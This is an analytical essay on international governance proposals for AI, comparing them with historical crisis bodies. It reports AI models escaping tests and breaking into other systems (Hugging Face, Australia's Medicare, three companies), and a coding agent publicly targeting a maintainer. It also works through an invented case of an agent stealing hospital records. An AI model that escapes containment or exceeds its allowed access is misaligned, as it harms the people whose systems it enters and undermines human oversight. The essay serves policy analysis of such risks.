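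Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the low one for feasibility has held up best. Companies have raised, without governments, the kind of sums he thought might require several states. The US government's treatment of Britain's testers suggests that allies could not count on equal access. China would be outside the project and might see it as a threat, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase.

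Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a looser alliance in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would protect its chip supply, develop AI quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the technology's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually its rivals would be better off joining than competing.

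Scher and colleagues classify Amodei's proposed coalition as racing ahead while slowing opponents. They object that nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, so a coalition that won the race would still face the danger it had created. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar argument in his 2024 reply, *The Hopium Wars*, calling the competition a suicide race. Amodei leads a company that would benefit from a policy of fast development by democracies. In September 2026 he called for slower development, which fits his proposal only if the coalition already has a comfortable lead.

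### Containment standards and a registry

Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published a narrower proposal on 13 October, according to CNA. They want an international body to oversee standards for containing AI models that are good at hacking, and to keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. Developers would at first keep such models on computers with no connection to outside networks. The scientists argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

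This proposal most directly addresses what went wrong in 2026, when models escaped from tests and entered other people's systems. The body would only need to judge whether a test environment is secure, not how dangerous AI might become. LeCun, who did not sign, says the incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential threat. He may be right, but containment standards address engineering failures. A stronger objection came from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, who said days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. If she is right, Europe does not need another body. But the Act is European law, and the models that attacked Hugging Face and broke into Australia's Medicare both came from an American company. CNA does not name any governments that would found the body.

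The table compares the proposals on who would join first, what would start them and what companies would do.

| Proposal | First members | Trigger | Role of companies | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway's call | UN member states | the 2026 breaches, then capability thresholds | accept testing and outside evaluators | set standards, enable verification |
| Belfield's agency | countries with safety institutes | evidence from model tests | report to national regulators | set standards, audit data centres |
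| Scher and colleagues' agreement | United States and China | leaders' fear of superintelligence | submit to inspection | ban or approve training runs |
| Belfield's joint project | United States and allies | cost of training | partners | build and control models |
| Amodei's coalition | democracies | competition with rivals | build the models | withhold chips, share benefits |
| Scientists' letter | none named | the 2026 breaches | isolate models, report incidents | oversee containment, keep a registry |

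### Which incidents would count

Both a registry and a warning channel need a rule for deciding which incidents concern other countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight questions for officials to answer in order, leading to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments must coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

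In an invented example, a firm in country A tells an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices. The agent finds a password online and uses it to enter the computers of a hospital group in country B. It copies the records of 9,000 staff to a rented server in country C. It also gains access to the system that releases drugs to the wards but does nothing with it. The hospital group notices two days later, and the agent's developer shuts the agent down.

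| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes, the logs show what the agent did |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? | No |
| 3. Did AI help with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal a model, or did the developer lose control? | No, the developer could still stop the agent |
| 4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | No, so officials assess it alone |
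| 5. What harm did it do, and how severe was it on a scale of 1 to 5? | A loss of privacy, level 2 |
| 6. Does containing it need other countries' help? | Yes, from C, where the copied files are |
| 7. Is there permanent damage that affects other countries? | No, the staff are all in B |
| 8. Did it reveal a danger to others that only narrowly failed to do harm? | Yes, other hospitals use the same drug system |

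The harm is below level 4, so the result is an alert. If agents instead broke into 40 hospitals in six countries in one month through the same weakness, the answer to question 4 would change and officials would assess the break-ins together. The incident would escalate if the combined harm reached level 4.

A yes to question 3 escalates an incident at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) justify this on the grounds that the time to act may be short and no single company or government can see the whole danger. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model but not what the thief is doing with it. The international health rules similarly require a report for even a single case of smallpox.

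"Loss of control" is hard to define. An OpenAI model broke out of a test before it attacked Hugging Face, which would presumably qualify. But Gomez and colleagues also examined a real case in which a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. They classified it as loss of control but gave it only an alert. Two governments could interpret the term differently and disagree about whether an incident calls for an emergency meeting or just a memo.

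Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten cases and got five escalations, two alerts and three discards. Because they designed the questions and judged the cases themselves, the exercise is more useful for finding faults than for proving that the method works. One fault concerns harm spread over many people. They rated neither a flood of sexual deepfakes nor psychological harm to chatbot users as reaching level 4 in any single category, yet listed both as escalated. They suggest treating such long-running harm the way banks treat fraud, by agreeing on a normal level and acting when harm rises abnormally above it.

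They also found that existing laws tend to apply only after harm has occurred. California's law on frontier models counts the theft of a model as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. Its threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the hypothetical hospital case would fall far below it.

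The questions would probably have led to at least an alert for the Medicare breach, but only if someone had asked them. Gomez and colleagues note that developers see most incidents first but have the least reason to report them, and conclude that reporting should be mandatory.

### Plans filed before a crisis

A report is useful only if its recipients know how to respond. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and say little about what happens when prevention fails. Even very reliable prevention is likely to fail eventually. If developers had a 99 per cent chance of preventing each of 100 independent disasters, their chance of preventing all of them would be about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰).

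Mengesha blames the neglect on incentives. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a cloud company could spend $10 million a year on being ready to cut off a runaway model, and that this would save society $40 million in expected harm. If the company received only $2 million of that saving, it would lose money, even though society as a whole would gain. Uncertainty makes this worse. In climate cooperation experiments that Mengesha cites, players stopped contributing enough when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold was.

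His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but cannot improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and might find, for example, that two developers both relied on a cloud provider to cut off a model, while the provider was waiting for a regulator's order.

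A company with good plans could earn access to public computing or government contracts. The company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised. Mengesha thinks a global registry is unrealistic for now and proposes starting within one country or between two, without waiting for a crisis. These registries would use compatible formats so that they could connect later.

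The main objection, which he accepts, is that companies could file impressive plans that they lack the means or intention to carry out. Countries' evaluations of their own readiness before COVID-19 were similarly unreliable. Regular exercises, which Mengesha also recommends, would test companies' readiness better than the documents.

### What Chatham House wants ready

In a March 2026 Chatham House study, Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much before a crisis. They ask what kind of crisis produces lasting rules and what governments should prepare, rather than which agreement would be best. They compare three crises, chosen because the responses to them differed.

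| Crisis | Type of response | Their explanation of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | interventionist | Every major economy suffered, experts understood the cause, and central banks and ministries already had the power to act |
| WannaCry, 2017 | networked | British officials and private experts had informal contacts and a simple fix, but no international body had authority |
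| COVID-19 | improvised | Governments disputed the origin of the virus, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines |

They draw four factors from these cases. Leaders must present the event as a shared problem rather than one country's failure. Someone whom others accept as legitimate must be able to decide quickly. Institutions or procedures must already exist to carry out decisions. And enough governments and companies must still want the change after the emergency passes.

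They argue that a crisis is therefore most likely to lead to lasting rules if its harm is obvious and falls equally on the major powers, and if it happens in a field with trusted experts and existing ways to cooperate. Finance and critical infrastructure fit these conditions best, while an AI-made disease with a disputed origin would fit them badly, for the same reasons COVID-19 did.

The study's condition about equal harm is probably too strict. The study cites the nuclear conventions as a success, but Chernobyl hurt some countries far more than others, and everyone knew whose reactor had exploded. Those conventions required little of governments, and equal harm may matter more when an agreement requires a lot. The AI incidents that followed the study that summer met few of its conditions, since the damage was small and fell mainly on Australia and one company. There has been little binding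 international action since, as the study would have predicted.

Their advice is detailed:

- Governments should draft agreements now, fixing the main duties and leaving separate parts that they can adapt to the crisis. A draft amendment to phase down certain refrigerant gases existed for years before governments adopted it in 2016.
- AI safety institutes should get money and a formal role in emergencies. Their international network should run teams of experts who can cross borders, starting with allies that already share intelligence.
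- National laws should say in advance which events give officials emergency powers over AI, and courts should be able to review their use.
- Developers should build in ways to interrupt dangerous outputs and shut a model down, and set up emergency contacts with governments and one another.
- Governments should practise together, investigate causes jointly and help poorer countries prepare, so that others do not once again write the rules for them.

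A crisis would therefore trigger the network's role as the coordinating body, and companies would supply information but have no vote. The network's power would depend on what each government allowed it to do at home, which for now is very little, since members cannot even insist on testing one another's models.

Drafting an agreement in advance does not ensure that governments will adopt it. Microsoft had already proposed a cybersecurity body when WannaCry struck, but governments did not use the plan. A draft AI agreement would save months of work after a disaster, but the United States and China would still have to support its terms.

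## The cases compared: how fast bodies formed and whom they admitted

A draft agreement can save time only after governments have met. Governments first met within four months of Herstatt's closure, the oil embargo and Lehman's failure. In each case, they then took longer to found a body than they had taken to meet. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) took another four and a half months to found, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) another nine.

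The table measures the first two intervals from the trigger and the last from the body's founding. For the AI arrangements of 2026, the trigger is the July breach of Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The table omits the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, which left no standing body, and the American nuclear institute and emergency response team, which each served one country.

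| Body or arrangement | Trigger | First joint meeting | Founding | Founding members | Role of firms | First widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Herstatt closes, 1974 | 76 days | about 6 months | 12 countries | consulted | 26 years |
| Financial Stability Forum | Russia's default, 1998 | about 2 months | 6 months | G7 | not members | 4 months |
| Financial Stability Board | Lehman fails, 2008 | 61 days | 199 days | 24 countries and jurisdictions | consulted | none in 17 years |
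| Vienna Initiative | Lehman fails, 2008 | 130 days | 130 days | about 13 countries, IMF, public lenders | signed commitments | about 3 years |
| International Energy Agency | oil cuts, 1973 | 117 days | 394 days | 16 countries | advisers | about 2 years |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Hiroshima, 1945 | 171 days | 12 years | open to all states | not members | open from the start |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators | Chernobyl, 1986 | 17 months | 3 years | nearly all nuclear operators | members | few left to admit |
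| FIRST (computer response teams) | WANK worm, 1989 | unclear | under 15 months | 11 teams | members by 1993 | by 1993 |
| Conficker Working Group | worm appears, 2008 | 74 days | 83 days | Microsoft and 16 partners | members | about a month |
| Revised health regulations | SARS alert, 2003 | WHO already met yearly | 803 days | all WHO members | not members | open from the start |
| US-China incident channel | Hugging Face breach, 2026 | 2 to 3 months | announced, no standing body | 2 governments | none | closed to others |
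| White House accord | Hugging Face breach, 2026 | 2 to 3 months | signed, no standing body | 6 American companies | signatories | none |
| Paris Call | Hugging Face breach, 2026 | about 4 months | signed, no standing body | 6 governments, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | signatories | open to new signatories |
| Companies' standards body | Hugging Face breach, 2026 | 2 to 3 months | planned | 3 companies | members | not yet founded |

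### Treaties, charters and existing meetings

Of the seven bodies founded without a treaty, five formed within seven months. The two founded by treaty took 13 months and 12 years. But governments adopted the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents 153 days after Chernobyl, which was less time than they took to found the FSB without a treaty. How much members promised seems to matter at least as much as the legal form. The accident treaty required governments to report accidents and share some data, while the IEA's treaty required them to store oil and share some of it.

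The fast bodies also grew out of existing groups. The G10 governors met every month, the FSB replaced the Financial Stability Forum, and the Conficker researchers knew one another from work on earlier worms. WANO, the nuclear operators' association, took three years partly because no group had linked operators on both sides of the Cold War. The signatories of the Paris Call are also using an existing group. The Canadian prime minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives a role to the international network of AI safety institutes.

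The revised health regulations are the main exception. WHO already had a staff, a yearly assembly and a half-finished draft, but changing the duties of almost every state in the world was still slow.

These are small numbers, and some, such as the Financial Stability Forum's, depend on which event counts as the trigger.

### Who waited, and which firms got in

These bodies quickly admitted outsiders whose help they needed. The Conficker group added the national registries within weeks, and the G20 gave China, India and Brazil seats within months once the rich countries needed their support. Being harmed was not enough to earn a country a seat, as Thailand's exclusion shows. Outsiders whose help was not needed could wait decades, as they did at the Basel Committee.

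Firms were full members of the Conficker group, FIRST and WANO. These bodies shared warnings, repaired systems or inspected plants, and did not write legally binding rules for companies. The Basel Committee, the FSB and the IEA, which set rules for an industry or shared out its product, consulted firms without giving them a vote. The Vienna Initiative relied on promises the banks signed.

The AI arrangements do not follow this division of labour. In the White House accord, the companies whose models escaped are making the promises, and companies signed the Paris Call beside governments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth. Signing as an equal gives a company a say without putting it under anyone else's authority.

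### Why states restrict membership

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that states design institutions deliberately to serve their own goals. They offer three conjectures about membership:

1. Membership is more restricted when members are more tempted to cheat. Cooperation is harder to sustain in a large group, and if a small group can keep the benefits to itself, others have a reason to pay the price of joining.
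2. Membership is more restricted when states are unsure what others want. A costly entry condition separates committed states from those that would join only to take the benefits.
3. Membership is more inclusive when states disagree sharply about how to divide the gains. With two rivals, one side's gain looks like the other's loss. With many members that matters less, and there are more bargains to strike.

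The IEA fits the first two conjectures. Holding 90 days of oil imports in reserve is expensive, so a government that did not mean to share would have little reason to join. Members can also deny shared oil to outsiders. FIRST's sponsors and site visits work as an entry test too.

WHO lets every state join even though governments have a strong temptation to hide outbreaks, which seems to contradict the first conjecture. The explanation is that a health body with restricted membership could not confine its benefits or risks to its members, and a virus from a non-member would still reach them. Koremenos and colleagues make the same exception for chemicals that destroy ozone, because it is almost impossible to stop outsiders from benefiting from other countries' restraint.

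The G20's expansion of the FSB fits the third conjecture, since a wider group could settle seats and IMF money in one negotiation. The Pandemic Agreement fits it too, because the argument over who gets vaccines is taking place in the most inclusive body of all. The agreement's negotiation is also the slowest in this history, but that doesn't contradict the conjecture, which concerns who will be invited.

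They also expect voting power to be more unequal where contributions are more unequal. The IEA's votes weighted by oil consumption, the reserved seats on the nuclear agency's Board and the FSB's extra seats for large economies all fit this pattern. Such shares are hard to change once states have fixed them. Japan and Germany have been unable to gain permanent seats on the UN Security Council since the victors of the Second World War allocated them in 1944–45.

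The theory is limited here because its conjectures rest on different assumptions and so can conflict. For AI, the temptation to cheat and uncertainty about rivals' intentions favour a small group, while the dispute over who profits favours a large one.

A more serious limitation is that Koremenos and colleagues set aside crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones, and many of these bodies began in such crises. The founders of the Basel Committee were largely the countries whose central bank governors already met in Basel, and the Conficker researchers recruited people they knew. The conjectures probably explain whom a body admits in its tenth year better than whom it admits in its first month.

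### Five states and one standard

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that a group seeking deep cooperation should start with the most committed states and admit the others later. The founders can then set a high standard before reluctant states have a vote.

In an example with invented numbers, five states are considering a body that would inspect dangerous laboratories. State A wants 10 inspections a year, B wants 9, C wants 6, D wants 4 and E wants 2. There are none at present. Members vote on adding or removing one inspection at a time. Each member supports any change that moves the number towards its own preference, and a change passes if four-fifths of the members support it.

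If all five states join together, a change needs four votes. A, B, C and D vote for each increase up to four inspections, but D and E vote against a fifth, so the standard stops at four. The result is different if the states join in order of commitment.

| Stage | Votes needed for a change | Standard | Who wants it lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B found the body | 2 of 2 | 9 | nobody |
| C joins | 3 of 3 | 9 | C |
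| D joins | 4 of 4 | 9 | C, D |
| E joins | 4 of 5 | 9 | C, D, E |

The same five states, with the same preferences and voting rule, end up with 9 inspections instead of 4. This result depends on the voting rule. If a simple majority could change the standard, C, D and E would lower it to 6 as soon as E joined, the same level a majority would have chosen if all five had started together. Founders who use this strategy therefore need a rule that makes the standard hard to lower. The IEA's founders had such a rule for voting weights, which members can change only unanimously.

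The example also assumes that the latecomers want to join. Suppose a state loses one point for every inspection above or below the number it prefers, and a state outside the body has no inspections. C loses 3 points inside and 6 outside, so it joins. D loses 5 inside and 4 outside, and E loses 7 inside and 2 outside. Both stay out unless membership brings other benefits worth more than 1 point to D and more than 5 to E.

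Trade agreements provide some evidence for the argument. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization, found that each increased its members' trade most when it had the fewest members. The effect shrank as more states joined and eventually became too small to distinguish from chance. Some of that decline may have other causes, such as the early members having the highest tariffs left to cut.

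Gilligan (2004) disputes the history, pointing out that GATT did not select members for their commitment. It admitted India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world, in 1948 and later gave former colonies easy entry. The IMF opened with 39 members and showed little concern for whether they supported stable exchange rates. Gilligan also disputes the logic, arguing that a body has to choose between broad membership and deep cooperation only if every member must meet the same standard.

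The five states illustrate his point. If each promised only the number of inspections it preferred, they would carry out 31 in total. A common standard of 4 gives 20, and if A, B and C each carry out 9 while D and E stay out, the total is 27. But separate promises work badly where the weakest member can endanger everyone. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in E can attack computers in A, however many inspections A carries out.

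Some bodies instead admitted many states from the start. Chesterman notes that twentieth-century human rights norms deliberately began with undemanding commitments that many states would accept. Governments are now trying both approaches for AI. In September, G7 ministers discussed a technology stability board to evaluate models, according to Arab48, citing the Canadian Press. The UN General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on AI on 15 December to build support for its next Global Dialogue in May 2027.

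### Rules that latecomers did not write

Admitting states in sequence raised the standard from 4 to 9 by moving nearly all of the loss from the founders to the latecomers, and it left the members no better off overall. With the standard at 4, A and B lose 11 points between them and the other three lose 4. At 9, A and B lose 1 point and the other three lose 15. The total loss rises slightly, from 15 to 16.

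A latecomer may even join a body that has made it worse off. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the world*, attributes this to "go-it-alone power", the founders' ability to proceed without the others, which removes the option of leaving things as they were. Suppose the four other states stop selling E advanced chips that are worth 6 points to it. E lost 2 points before the body existed. It now loses 8 by staying out and 7 by joining, so it joins voluntarily, even though it is 5 points worse off than before. Gruber based his argument on European monetary union and the North American trade agreement.

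The first Basel Accord is a milder example. It required banks to hold no capital against loans to rich countries' governments, but the full 8 per cent against foreign-currency loans to most other governments. Many countries that later adopted the accord therefore accepted a rule that made lending to the founders' governments cheaper than lending to their own.

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) by a declaration in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF lists countries whose controls are weak, and banks then cut business with them. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards, although it has only about 40 members. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, wants a standards body for AI on this model. It would judge governments rather than inspect companies, and encourage trade in AI only among countries that comply, according to a summary of his *Foreign Affairs*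 article by the Bulgarian news site Actualno. He thinks governments could build it in months.

Defenders of such bodies usually argue that latecomers get a tested rulebook they could not have written themselves, and that waiting for everyone would have produced nothing. This is often true of technical rules, but it is less convincing where a rule reflects the founders' interests, as it did in the treatment of government debt.

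### Bhopal and the climate panel

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It killed thousands of people, far more than the roughly 30 who died within months of the Chernobyl explosion. Governments founded no international agency for the safety of chemical plants.

Smaller steps followed. American chemical engineers opened a centre for process safety in 1985, and Canadian producers began a voluntary code, Responsible Care, that industry associations elsewhere copied. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents in 1993, but few countries have ratified it.

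The gas from Bhopal stayed in India, so no other government had to explain to its own citizens why nobody had warned them. India and Union Carbide fought over compensation for the next four years, and the company settled in 1989 for $470 million. After a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia leaked a chemical in August 1985 that sent more than 100 people to hospital, Congress passed a law in 1986 requiring plants to tell local communities what chemicals they stored. The Medicare breach resembles Bhopal in one respect, since in both cases an American company harmed people in another country.

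Chesterman claims that major institutional change requires a crisis, not that every crisis brings change, so Bhopal does not refute him. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a better test because no single disaster prompted it. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, three years after scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, warned of unprecedented warming. The American drought of 1988 drew attention to the climate that summer, but planning for the panel had begun the year before.

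Governments could accept the IPCC easily because it only assesses research and cannot tell a country to cut emissions. Member governments also approve the summaries of its reports line by line. Any UN member may join. Chesterman could reply that such a panel is not a major change, and he cites climate policy as a case where scientists largely agree but action is still difficult.

The FATF is harder for Chesterman to explain. The G7 founded it out of concern about drug money, not in response to a particular disaster, yet it can do real economic damage to a country. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of possible models for AI, includes two more bodies that did not follow an accident, the physics laboratory CERN and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Governments planned the aviation body during the Second World War,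 however, and Chesterman could count the war as its crisis. So a crisis is not strictly necessary, even for a body with influence over its members, but it is a common route and often a faster one.

### What a list of founded bodies leaves out

Most of the cases in the table were included because a body was founded, so the table can show how often a crisis came before a new body, but not how often a crisis led to one. Suppose that 50 serious cross-border crises occurred in some period, that 8 of them led to a new body, and that governments founded 2 other bodies without a crisis. Then 80 per cent of the new bodies followed a crisis, but only 16 per cent of the crises produced a body. People who expect an AI disaster to bring about international rules need the second figure, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

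The list also probably makes founding look faster than it is. People readily connect a body to a bank failure 200 days earlier, but if the body appears nine years later, historians may not link the two. Failed attempts are also easy to overlook. The G22 never became a standing body, the UN's first Atomic Energy Commission closed after six years, and WannaCry produced no body at all. A fair count would start from a list of crises, including forgotten ones, drawn up before looking at what followed. The Chatham House comparison of three crises included one such failure, but three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

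It is too early to judge the AI rows, because only four to five months have passed since the Hugging Face breach. At the same point after their own triggers, the oil importers had only just held their first conference, the G20 had not yet founded the FSB, and the nuclear operators had not met. So the absence of a standing AI body in December 2026 is weak evidence that none will form.

### Where AI differs

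In the older cases, the trigger was usually hard to hide. Herstatt Bank closed, the price of oil rose, and a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's fallout. But an AI company may be the only one to know that its agent has broken into another system. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

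Existing laws do little to shorten this delay. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definitions in these laws. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation. AI incidents therefore have an additional interval before the three in the table, from the incident to the day governments hear of it.

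Nuclear power had about 150 operators when WANO began, and banking has thousands of firms. In AI, by contrast, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) described safety expertise and computing power as concentrated in a few companies, mostly American. A handful of firms can agree more easily than 150, but each refusal matters more, and there are few neutral experts. Peer review would also be harder than it was among the nuclear utilities, because engineers from one AI developer would be inspecting a direct competitor.

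Concentration also gives one government unusual power. In June the US government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update reports. No member of the Basel Committee could have closed a service in every other member's territory in that way.

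**Rivalry.** Soviet operators could join WANO without exposing military secrets. An outside inspector of AI would most need to examine things like a model's abilities and its developer's security, which are close to what companies and governments most want to protect. The United States and China also disagree about who should lead, and a rule that slows both equally would preserve the American advantage. In the theory of Koremenos and colleagues, this kind of dispute over relative gains makes agreement between two parties hardest.

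**Speed.** AI can change a good deal while governments negotiate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. Suppose that rate continues, and that governments write a computing threshold into the first draft of an agreement on the day of the trigger and never revise it. If they took as long as the FSB's founders, a developer could reach the same ability with 1.8 times less computing by the time the body opened. The factor would be 3.3 at the IEA's pace and about 340 at the Pandemic Agreement's.
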